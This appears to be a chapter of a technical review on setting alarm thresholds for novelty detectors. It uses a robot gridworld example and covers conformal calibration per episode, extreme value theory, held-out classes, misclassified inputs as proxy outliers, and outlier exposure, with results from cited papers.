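Alice can solve both problems by treating each episode as one input. She runs N normal episodes, records the highest novelty score in each, and applies the conformal rule to these N maxima. The steps within an episode can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. The robot can stop at the first step whose score passes the threshold, because the episode's highest score has then passed it too.

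With 199 calibration episodes, the p-value of a new episode is (1 + k)/200, where k is the number of calibration episodes that scored at least as high. A budget of 1% per episode allows an alarm when k is 0 or 1, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 199 maxima. With fewer than 99 calibration episodes, the rule can never raise an alarm at a 1% budget, because even an episode that scored above all of them would have a p-value greater than 1%.

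Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use this rule on robots performing surgical tasks such as picking up a needle. They take the maximum score from each of N successful episodes, rank these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold to the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They also note that the budget can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), so a budget of 5% needs at least 19 episodes. With a camera on the robot's wrist, their main model raised the alarm in 2.5% of successful test episodes. The average was 4.7% across four versions of the model that differed only in their random training seed.

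The robots also have a fixed camera with its own threshold, and either camera can raise the alarm. The guarantee covers each camera separately, so with a budget of α for each, up to 2α of normal episodes could end in a false alarm. To keep the total within α, an engineer can give each camera half the budget, but this roughly doubles the minimum number of episodes, from 99 to 199 for a total budget of 1%.

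Sentinel, a robot monitor from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), includes a detector that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree with one another. It adds up the scores in an episode instead of taking the highest. The sum can reveal a robot drifting slowly off course through many mildly unusual steps, but one very unusual step, such as lava in the next cell, may hardly change the total. The threshold was the 95% quantile of the scores from 50 normal episodes for each simulated task, and from only 10 for a real robot that pushes a chair. Ten episodes are too few to limit false alarms to 5%, because even if the threshold were the highest of the ten scores, the next normal episode would have a 9% chance of exceeding it. In the real test, this detector raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

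Fisher's method is a standard way to use the evidence from many steps by combining their p-values into one test. It adds up −2 log p over all the inputs and raises the alarm if the sum is too large. Bates and colleagues show that it gives too many false alarms with conformal p-values, even when the inputs are independent. All the p-values come from the same calibration set, so if its scores happen to be low, all the p-values are too small. With three new inputs for every calibration input, and a large number of both, a test designed for 5% false alarms would give 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction, but it assumes independent inputs, and an agent's steps are not independent.

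A single threshold for the whole episode can miss unusual scores if normal scores rise and fall in a regular way. If scores are always high while a robot grips an object, the threshold has to allow for that, so a moderately high score at a quiet moment won't raise an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time for robots that run on vision-language-action models. The method averages the scores at each step over one part of the calibration episodes. For each episode in the other part, it finds the largest scaled deviation from this average, and it uses these deviations to set how far above the average the threshold should be. The budget still applies to the whole episode.

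All of these rules require episodes to be exchangeable, and robots often move on to new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates on familiar tasks and describes exchangeability as only approximate on unseen ones. Its evidence that the thresholds still transfer is that successful episodes have similar score profiles on both kinds of task. Alice should also check the length of her episodes. A longer episode has more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on trips of 200 steps would cause too many false alarms on trips of 400.

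A false-alarm budget per episode makes the alarm much less sensitive at each step. If steps were independent, a budget of 1% per 200-step episode would allow about one false alarm in 20,000 steps. In the earlier example with normal scores on a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from 2.33 to 3.89. The detector's catch rate for the most conspicuous hazard, which has an average score of 4, would then fall from 95% to 54%. A hazard that lasted for several steps would give the detector several chances, but the robot may enter lava after only one step.

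### Budgets too small to count

If a false stop is very expensive, Alice may want at most one per 10,000 episodes. The conformal rule would require at least 9,999 calibration episodes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, can let her use fewer by extrapolating from the highest scores she has.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, when waves overwhelmed the Dutch dikes and more than 1,800 people died. Scientists then had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, although records of such waves were scarce or missing. Alice likewise needs a threshold that normal scores will almost never exceed, although she has few or no normal scores that high.

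Siffer and colleagues use a method called peaks over threshold. By a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, if X is a random score and t is a high enough level, the amount by which X exceeds t follows nearly the same family of distributions for almost any original distribution:

P(X − t > x, given that X > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The parameter σ sets its scale and γ its shape. If γ is positive, very high scores are relatively common. If it is negative, the scores have a maximum that they can never exceed. In between, at γ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). The method goes as follows:

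1. Collect n normal scores. Siffer and colleagues generally use about 1,000.
2. Choose an initial level t, which must be lower than the final threshold. They take the 98% quantile.
3. Subtract t from each score above it. With 1,000 scores, this gives N = 20 excesses, or peaks.
4. Fit γ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make these peaks most probable.
5. Choose the false alarm rate q and compute the threshold, z = t + (σ/γ) · ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1).

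The share of scores above t is N/n. Multiplying this share by the Pareto probability of exceeding z, setting the product equal to q, and solving for z gives the last formula. When γ = 0, the formula becomes z = t + σ · log(N/(qn)).

Suppose Alice has 1,000 scores, 20 of which are peaks above t = 10. If σ is 1 and she wants a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, her threshold is 13.3 when γ is −0.2, 15.3 when γ is 0, and 19.4 when γ is 0.2. Twenty peaks are too few to tell these cases apart, because the standard error of an estimate of γ near zero is about 0.2. If γ is really 0 but Alice estimates −0.2, her false alarm rate will be 7.6 in 10,000 instead of one. If she estimates 0.2, the rate will be about one in 620,000, and the alarm will miss every hazard that scores between 15.3 and 19.4.

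More peaks would reduce this error, but she can get them from the same data only by lowering t. The theorem is exact only in the limit as t approaches the top of the distribution. If t is too low, the fit will include ordinary scores that do not follow the Pareto formula. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance from too few peaks and bias from scores outside the tail. Siffer and colleagues add that the fit is likely to fail altogether if the initial sample is too small.

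They tested their method on independent values from a bell curve, where the correct threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 is 3.09. The threshold's error was small and shrank as more values arrived. But a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the false alarm rate. A threshold 5% too low, at 2.94, would give 1.7 false alarms per 1,000 values. A bell curve is also an easier test than a neural network's scores, because the shape of their tail is unknown.

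The method assumes independent scores from a distribution that does not change, and Siffer and colleagues leave dependent data to future work. Alice should therefore fit the tail to each episode's highest score rather than to the scores of single steps. Her 199 episodes would give only four peaks above the 98% quantile, so she would need about a thousand episodes to get twenty. That is a tenth of what the conformal rule requires, but it gives her an estimate instead of a guarantee, and the estimate depends on the shape of a tail from which she has very little data.

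Changing conditions can also leave the threshold too high. Siffer and colleagues developed a version that measures each value against a recent average and updates the threshold as new peaks arrive. They ran it on satellite measurements of a magnetic field. The signal tended to jump above its trend for the first 8,000 minutes and below it afterwards. The upper threshold stayed high because the method kept all the early peaks, so they suggest keeping only the most recent ones. An operator could easily miss this kind of failure because a threshold that is too high suppresses alarms instead of producing a stream of false ones.

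### The detection rate remains unknown

All these rules control false alarms just as well when the novelty score is useless. If a software fault replaced every cell's score with a random number, the p-values would still be valid, and a budget of 1% would still give 1% false alarms on ordinary cells. But the alarm would also go off for only 1% of lava cells. Alice could not find the fault by checking the false alarm rate on fresh normal data, no matter how often she checked.

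Working detectors can also differ in ways that calibration does not reveal. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN to 5% false alarms, it missed about half of the house numbers. A second detector, SNGP, missed 5.0% of them at the same false-alarm rate and with the same image classes. But on a collection of object photographs, SNGP missed 14.1% and ODIN missed 4.3%.

Researchers who report a detection rate have had examples of what they wanted to catch. Siffer and colleagues' method detected 86% of the malicious traffic in network records where others had already labelled the attacks. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera detector caught 95.6% of failures, but they had deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures in their test set, for example by moving the tissue or freezing the camera. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* acknowledges that a formal guarantee on detecting failures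 would require calibrating on failed episodes as well as successful ones.

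## Holding out part of the training data as a substitute for novelty

Alice has no examples of lava, but she can make dirt novel by deleting every dirt cell from the training data and training a new perception system on only the grass and target cells. She then scores the dirt cells with a detector built on the new system. Dirt is now a proxy outlier, and she has as many examples of it as she likes. She can measure the detection rate for dirt, though not for lava. The same method works with any natural division of the data, such as object classes, hospitals, seasons or, for an agent, training environments.

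Researchers in open-set recognition, who build classifiers that must reject inputs from unknown classes, have used this method for more than a decade. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommends choosing the rejection threshold by "cross-class validation", which treats a few of the known classes as unknown in each round. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) uses the same idea for testing. It moves all the examples of a random combination of P classes from the training data to the test data, and repeats this with other combinations. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) holds out about half the classes to choose its parameters. So does *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), which then retrains the final model on all the classes, so the model put into use is not the one evaluated on the held-out classes.

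Holding out classes did not always remove the need for real outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) divides the classes into groups and trains one classifier per group, treating that group as outliers. With 100 classes and five groups, each classifier learns to separate 20 classes from the other 80. The method still needs a small set of real outlier images to choose which version of each classifier to keep.

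### Tuning a score on held-out classes

The method of Mondal and colleagues uses only the data on which the network trained. For a dataset with n classes, it works as follows:

1. Draw M classes at random and train a new network on the remaining n − M.
2. Repeat this for N different draws, which gives N networks, each with its own set of unseen classes.
3. For each network, sample S tuning sets with equal numbers of kept and held-out inputs.
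4. Search for the detector parameters with the highest AUROC, averaged over all N networks and S tuning sets.
5. Do this for several values of M. For each, draw fresh tuning sets from the same networks, recompute the average AUROC, and keep the M with the best result.
6. Use the chosen parameters with the original network, which trained on all n classes.

The averaging in step 4 keeps one lucky or unlucky draw from deciding the outcome. If M is too small, the held-out classes cover little of the range of novel inputs that might appear, and if it is too large, the retrained networks no longer resemble the original. Mondal and colleagues expect held-out classes to be hard cases because they come from the same collection as the rest of the data. They conjecture that a detector tuned on hard cases will also recognise inputs that differ more obviously from the training data.

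They tested the method on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on two versions of the larger ImageNet collection, with 200 and 1,000 classes. They held out one to five classes for CIFAR-10 and 50 to 300 for the 1,000-class ImageNet. All five detectors they tested have parameters to tune. For KNN, the nearest-neighbour score, the parameter is k. The other four modify the network's internal activations before computing an energy score. ReAct caps them at a maximum, ASH sets the small ones to zero, and VRA and PLF apply functions made of straight segments, with three and seven parameters respectively.

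Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two proxies that need no retraining, images of pure Gaussian noise and adversarial images. Earlier researchers had used Gaussian noise to tune detectors for ImageNet. Adversarial images are made by adding perturbations computed from the gradient of the network's loss. Mondal and colleagues describe adversarial tuning as new to this field, although Lee and colleagues had already tuned on adversarial images in 2018. Both proxies have a strength setting, the noise level or the size of the perturbation, which Mondal and colleagues chose by the same resampling they used to choose M.

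For a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, VRA reached an AUROC of 71.8% when tuned on noise, 85.7% when tuned on adversarial images and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. The 0.5-point gap between the last two is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was 0.8 points for adversarial images and 0.6 for held-out classes. The results from tuning on noise varied much more, by 9.7 points.

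The next table shows how often held-out classes gave the highest AUROC of the three. Each detector has 12 comparisons for CIFAR and 15 for ImageNet, where two network designs shared the 1,000-class version.

| Detector | Parameters | Held-out classes best, CIFAR (of 12) | Held-out classes best, ImageNet (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
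| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

Held-out tuning does best with PLF, which has the most parameters and so the most room to overfit to noise or adversarial images. Even there, Mondal and colleagues overstate the result. They write that it did best on all five outlier collections for PLF on one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, but by their AUROC values it did best on three. Tuning on noise did better on the other two, including images of textures, where it reached 95.4% against 90.3%. ASH did better with adversarial images or noise than with held-out classes on every ImageNet test. With a CIFAR-100 network and handwritten digits as outliers, ASH reached 83.1% after adversarial tuning and only 73.8% with held-out classes. Held-out tuning's ten wins with KNN on CIFAR are mostly by a few tenths of a point or less, because k made little difference there.

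A second comparison, with detectors tuned on real outliers, casts some doubt on the conjecture about hard cases. Researchers call outliers that closely resemble the normal data near-OOD and those that plainly differ far-OOD. Across five detectors and four datasets, tuning on held-out data beat tuning on real outliers in 12 of 20 cases for near-OOD images, but in only 4 of 20 for far-OOD images, and in none of the ten far-OOD cases on ImageNet. The largest far-OOD loss on ImageNet was 3.4 points, for PLF on the full dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the real outliers, since they came from collections that also appear among the test sets (TinyImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). Still, the parameters that suited hard cases were not reliably the best for easy cases.

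Choosing M was also a weak point. On the 200-class ImageNet, the procedure picked the smallest option, ten classes, for four of the five detectors. That was the worst of the four options on the real test sets for ASH (average AUROC of 88.4% against 89.3%) and PLF (87.1% against 88.0%). One likely reason is that each M produces a different test. A network trained with only ten classes held out has seen more of the data and may separate those classes more easily, which raises its AUROC without making its parameters better for new outliers. The losses are small, and Mondal and colleagues fairly call the results robust to M in most cases.

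### How much the tuning set matters

Mondal and colleagues argue against borrowed outliers mainly because the choice of tuning set can change which detector looks best. When they tuned several detectors on different outlier collections, the share of missed outliers varied enough to change the ranking. By contrast, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, reports that tuning ODIN on six different collections gave similar miss rates on all three test collections. The two findings are compatible, because ODIN has only two parameters, a temperature and a perturbation size, and the test used a single network on CIFAR-10.

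Evidence from medical images is closer to Mondal and colleagues' view. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) computed the Mahalanobis score from every layer of one network, using ink marks on skin images as the novelty. The AUROC depended so strongly on the layer that the paper recommends a full parameter search before comparing methods. Such a search needs outliers, and the best layer may differ for another kind of novelty.

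Held-out tuning requires training extra networks. CIFAR-10 needed 50 (five values of M, ten draws each), CIFAR-100 needed 80, and the full ImageNet needed 30 for each network design. Mondal and colleagues put each experiment at about 30 minutes on a workstation, which can hardly include training a network on ImageNet from scratch. They acknowledge that the method could require too much computation for large language models. Tuning on noise or adversarial images needs no extra networks, so the retraining may not be worthwhile for a detector with a single parameter.

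The procedure tunes only the score, so Alice would still have to set the alarm threshold by scoring her calibration set with the final network. She can't reuse a threshold from the retrained networks, because each network scores on its own scale.

### Setting the threshold on held-out classes

*Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* (Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez, 2023) uses held-out classes to set the threshold for classifiers that learn classes one after another and must detect new ones. For each known class, the method measures how many standard deviations the similarity between an input's features and the class falls below the usual value for that class. It flags the input as novel when this number exceeds η for every known class. An earlier system, SHELS, fixed η at 1, which gives a false alarm rate of about 16% if the similarities are normally distributed.

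To choose η, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez leave out each known class in turn and train a model on the others. They find the η that best balances accuracy on the known classes against detection of the left-out one, and average the results over the left-out classes. For comparison, they compute the best η from the actual new class, which they call "cheating". The table gives results for five known classes, averaged over ten runs. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of normal inputs that the system accepted and classified correctly, and the second is the percentage of novel inputs it caught.

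| Images | η from held-out classes | η from the new class | Result with η = 1 | Result with held-out η | Result with new-class η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.56 | 1.55 | 84.9 / 96.8 | 92.8 / 90.8 | 92.0 / 93.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 79.5 / 66.8 | 72.4 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 77.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.17 | 0.62 | 55.0 / 54.9 | 30.2 / 86.1 | 47.2 / 62.2 |

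The held-out classes gave almost exactly the threshold that the new class would have given on digits, but one that was much too low on photographs. If the scores followed a bell curve, an η of 0.17 would flag 43% of normal inputs. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez describe the loss of accuracy on known classes as slight, but it was 25 points on CIFAR-10. The classifier was poor to begin with, and a weak classifier probably cannot separate the held-out class from the remaining ones, so the search picks a threshold that catches novelty at the expense of accuracy on the known classes.

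This threshold isn't based on a false alarm budget. The search gives equal weight to accuracy on known classes and detection of the left-out class, regardless of how bad a needless stop is or how rare novelty is. Averaging is also a problem, because if the best η is 3 with dirt held out and 1 with grass held out, the average of 2 is too high for a novelty as faint as grass. Alice would do better to set the threshold from her false alarm budget and use the held-out terrains only to measure how much it catches. If it catches 95% of dirt and 40% of grass, she can decide whether a larger budget is worth the extra stops.

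### Misclassified inputs as proxies

The normal inputs that a classifier gets wrong are another, more easily obtained set of proxies for novel inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs both tend to receive lower softmax confidence than correctly classified ones. DeVries and Taylor (2018) built on this in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, using misclassified inputs to set the alarm threshold.

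The network has an extra output, a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the system mixes the predicted probabilities p with the correct answer y, as p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y, and adds a penalty proportional to −log c to the loss. A low c therefore reduces the total loss only on inputs that the network would otherwise get wrong. One can use 1 − c as a novelty score.

DeVries and Taylor chose the threshold with the lowest detection error, the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. They chose one threshold using real outliers and another using misclassified CIFAR-10 images, then tested both on a mixture of five outlier collections. Using the misclassified images instead of real outliers raised the error on three network designs from 10.9% to 12.7%, from 9.7% to 10.6%, and from 9.1% to 10.8%. For the plain softmax score, the error rose by at most 0.6 points. The misclassified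 images gave the stricter threshold in every test, so the extra errors were false alarms. DeVries and Taylor therefore call the misclassified images a "conservative proxy".

That caution isn't guaranteed outside their tests. It holds when outliers look more uncertain to the classifier than its own mistakes do. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review, cites a finding that misclassified normal inputs and unknown inputs have similar uncertainty. This explains why the proxy works, but it also means that the score can't tell the two apart. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the right label is a different quantity from novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these ordinary photographs from real outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as sure about images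 of striped textures, which they had never trained on, as about normal images. If a terrain classifier confidently labeled lava as "target", a threshold set on confusions between dirt and grass would miss the lava.

The proxy can also yield too few examples. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified between 3.5% and 5.4% of images, or a few hundred in a test set of 10,000. A more accurate classifier would yield fewer.

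### Dirt, grass and lava

Alice has only three terrains, so she can run the procedure by hand. Suppose her sensor records how green and how hot each cell is, and on each terrain both readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, grass is four units greener than dirt, target cells are eight units greener than grass, and all three are equally hot. The novelty score is the squared difference in greenness from the nearest known terrain, plus w times the squared difference in temperature, where w is a weight Alice has to tune.

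She holds out dirt first. The nearest remaining terrain is grass, four units away. With w = 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches 87% of dirt cells, with an AUROC of 0.991. With w = 0, which ignores temperature, it catches 92%, with an AUROC of 0.995. Then she holds out grass. The nearest remaining terrain is dirt, also four units away, so the results are the same. w = 0 does better in both trials because temperature never distinguishes her terrains and only adds noise.

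Now the robot meets lava that is exactly as green as dirt and ten units hotter. With w = 1, the detector would have caught nearly every lava cell. Tuning on dirt and grass set w to 0, which made the detector better at both. But with w = 0, lava scores the same as dirt, so the alarm goes off for only about 1% of it.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by restricting it to the features that best separated ImageNet from one outlier collection. This raised the AUROC on that collection but lowered it on two others. They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

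Alice could have avoided the mistake by holding out the hottest tenth of her normal cells instead of a terrain. Temperature would then have separated held-out from kept cells, and the tuning would have given it some weight. But she would have needed to suspect that heat matters and to have a sensor that records it.

The trials with dirt and grass are still worth running, because a failure is informative. If a software fault made the scores random, for example, the detector would catch only 1% of dirt, and Alice would notice. A success is less informative, because three terrains give at most three detection rates. If lava were a fourth terrain drawn from the same source as the others, it would have about a one in four chance of being harder to catch than all of them. With 100 classes, that chance would be about one in 101. But Alice chose terrains she expected the robot to meet, and lava is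 a hazard because she didn't expect it, so she can't rely on either estimate for lava.

Held-out trials can also make a detector look worse than it is. A system trained only on grass and target cells may never learn the features that distinguish dirt. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. The deployed system has one more terrain to learn from than any system Alice tests, so she should expect her measured rates to be too high or too low.

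Holding out more classes would reduce the role of chance, but the held-out data would still come from the same sensors, places and decisions about what to record as the remaining data. Mondal and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it makes the proxies hard to detect, and Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez drew their supposedly new classes from the same image collections as the known ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a failure that no such trial would expose. In one version of their gridworld, the robot has two sensors that always agree on grass, dirt and target cells, but lava looks like grass to one and like target to the other. A detector that reads only the first sensor could pass every trial with held-out dirt and still mistake lava for grass, because the sensors agree on every cell Alice has, held out or not.

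## Training against outliers borrowed from other datasets

Alice's held-out terrains come from her own recordings. She could also use other people's recordings of snow, sand, tarmac and water, and train her perception system to respond to them differently from normal cells. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named this method outlier exposure. The method trains a network on a large set of borrowed examples, called auxiliary outliers, in the hope that what it learns from them carries over to kinds of novelty it has never seen.

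### The training objective

A classifier usually learns by minimising −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability it gives to the correct class y of a normal input x. Outlier exposure adds a term for the auxiliary outliers x′. With K classes, the network minimises

average of −log f_y(x) over normal inputs + λ · average of −(1/K)(log f₁(x′) + … + log f_K(x′)) over auxiliary outliers.

The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, and λ sets the term's weight. Alice's classifier has three classes. If it gives a patch of snow a 98% probability of being grass and 1% each of being dirt or target, the term is 3.08. If it gives each class a third, the term is 1.10, its minimum. Alice can still base her novelty score on the maximum softmax probability, because the network has learned to spread probability across the classes for borrowed terrains.

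The method also works for models without classes. PixelCNN++ estimates the probability density of an image. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images, so its AUROC for house numbers was only 15.8%. They then trained it further, adding a penalty whenever an auxiliary outlier's negative log-likelihood did not exceed a normal image's by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC rose to 75.8%.

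### Results in 2018 and since

Hendrycks and colleagues used separate groups of outliers for training, choosing λ, and testing. For small photographs, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. For larger photographs, they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, without the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet. They chose λ using pure noise and altered normal images, such as the average of two photographs or a photograph cut into 16 shuffled pieces. They then tested on eight or nine other kinds of outlier.

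Their FPR95, the reverse of the one defined earlier, is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. The table gives this share and the AUROC, averaged over all the test outliers.

| Normal data | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, with outlier exposure | False alarms at 95% detection, softmax score | False alarms at 95% detection, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
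| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number classifier even got better at detecting emojis as outliers, although its auxiliary outliers were ordinary photographs. In some cases, though, the method helped much less than the averages suggest. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, the AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, with 69 other kinds of scene as the outliers, it rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. These are near-OOD cases, and in the second one the network probably learned little from the auxiliary data about telling one scene from another.

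The softmax baseline was also weak by later standards. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain outlier exposure with newer detectors. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax score missed 52.2% of outliers and outlier exposure missed 13.8%. The best method that used no outliers, a refinement of the Mahalanobis score called Mahalanobis++, missed 19.6%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as normal data, borrowed outliers improved detection less than a better score did. The softmax score missed 75.2% of outliers, outlier exposure missed 61.9%, and Mahalanobis++ missed 49.5%.

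### Which borrowed data help

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried using normal images with added noise as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers. A network can separate noisy images from clean ones without learning anything about what the clean ones show. Outliers from a generative network did slightly better, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, but real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

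The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100 and measured the AUPR, which summarizes how many alarms are real and how many outliers are caught. It was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. When they swapped the datasets, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. But they could cut 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 images with negligible loss of performance.

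The auxiliary outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers, as the emojis show, but it helped if they resembled the normal data. In text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the auxiliary sentences to look more like the normal ones. Otherwise the network could tell the two collections apart by some superficial cue and learn nothing more. But when they gave more weight to the most difficult auxiliary outliers, the detector improved on the hardest test outliers and became slightly worse on noise.

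### Training towards two energy levels

Outlier exposure says nothing about where the threshold should be. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant for the energy score that comes closer to setting one. It replaces the push towards equal probabilities with two target levels, m_in for normal inputs and m_out for outliers, where m_in is the lower. The added loss is

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over normal inputs + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over auxiliary outliers.

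If m_in is −9 and m_out is −3, an input with an energy of −7 receives a penalty of 4 when it is normal, because it is two units too high, and 16 when it is an outlier, because it is four units too low. If training brought every input to the right side of its level, any threshold between −9 and −3 would separate the two groups perfectly.

However, training only penalises violations, so some normal inputs will still have energies above m_in, and the loss does not fix what share. The levels do not come from a false alarm budget either. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), lists m_in, m_out and the weight of the added loss among the values that need tuning. Liu and colleagues found that setting m_in too low can make training difficult and detection worse. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* instead sets m_in to the median energy of its normal validation images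 and m_out to the median energy of its outlier validation images, both measured with the classifier before the extra training.

Another method in that study, WOODS, builds a limit on false alarms into training. It uses an unlabelled mixture of normal and novel inputs, such as a deployed system might collect, and minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts while keeping the false alarm rate on known normal inputs below a limit α. At first, the weight on one constraint grew without bound and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable only after several changes, including relaxing α from 5% to 10%.

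### What the network learns

Suppose Alice mixes normal readings and auxiliary outliers in equal numbers and trains a network to tell which group a reading comes from. Let p(x) be the density of the normal data at x, and a(x) that of the auxiliary data. The best possible network would assign x a probability p(x) / (p(x) + a(x)) of being normal, which depends only on the ratio r = p(x)/a(x).

Outlier exposure builds the same ratio into the class probabilities. Take an input that could belong to only one of the K classes if it were normal. The value of that class's probability that minimises the training objective is

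(r + λ/K) / (r + λ).

With Alice's three classes and λ = 0.5, this is 97% where normal data are ten times as dense as auxiliary data, 78% where they are equally dense, and 44% where auxiliary data are ten times as dense.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that many methods that train on outliers estimate combinations of the same core quantities. In its experiments with CIFAR-100 as normal data, outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 90.2%. A network with one extra class for the auxiliary outliers had the same average under two of the three scoring rules. The third rule did better than outlier exposure on house numbers (97.2% against 89.6%) but much worse on CIFAR-10 images (61.0% against 75.5%).

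The auxiliary set therefore serves as µ, the reference distribution of Steinwart and colleagues, and training provides no evidence about inputs that resemble neither the auxiliary set nor the normal data.

Suppose that Alice's sensor gives a single number. Normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 30 and standard deviation 2, and auxiliary readings follow one with mean 50 and the same standard deviation. The logarithm of the ratio of normal to auxiliary density is 200 − 5x, so the boundary between the groups is at 40. A typical grass reading of 30 has a log-ratio of 50, while a lava reading of 10 has a log-ratio of 150. A network that had learned the ratio perfectly would rate lava as more normal than grass, although lava lies ten standard deviations from the normal mean. A real network might extrapolate differently, but there would be no training readings near 10 to correct it.

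### A boundary or a region

Alice could instead accept only readings close to the normal ones, say from 25 to 35, which would catch lava at 10 without any auxiliary reading near it. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues compared these two approaches in neural networks in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022). An ordinary two-way classifier divides its internal feature space with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side, however far it is from the normal inputs. Their alternative, hypersphere classification, trains the network to map normal inputs close to a central point and outliers away from it, and uses the squared distance from that point as the novelty score.

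In the main test, one class of images is normal and all the others are anomalies. The auxiliary images come from a collection that contains none of the anomalous classes. On 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method, which used no outliers, had an AUROC of 91.6%. Hypersphere classification reached 97.3% and the ordinary classifier 97.7%, so the ordinary classifier's flat boundary did not hurt performance. Even with only 256 random auxiliary images, the ordinary classifier beat the earlier method. Hypersphere classification beat the ordinary classifier only when there were very few outliers, up to about 8 on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

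*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this work, suggests that so few images work so well because each photograph contains informative features at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. Blurring 64 auxiliary images, which removes the fine detail, quickly lowered the AUROC on ImageNet, even when the blur was slight.

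Liznerski and colleagues also trained with a single auxiliary image. With the best image for each class, hypersphere classification had an average AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. With the worst image, its AUROC fell to 43.3% on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary classifier's fell to 26.3% on ImageNet. For hypersphere classification, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones. But they found the best images by scoring each candidate on the test anomalies, which Alice can't do without examples of lava.

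Borrowed photographs helped less, or not at all, in several other tests:

- When most classes were normal and only one was anomalous, both methods needed more auxiliary images, probably because the normal data were more diverse.
- On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, the number of auxiliary images made little difference. Hypersphere classification had an AUROC of about 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a specialised method had about 99%.
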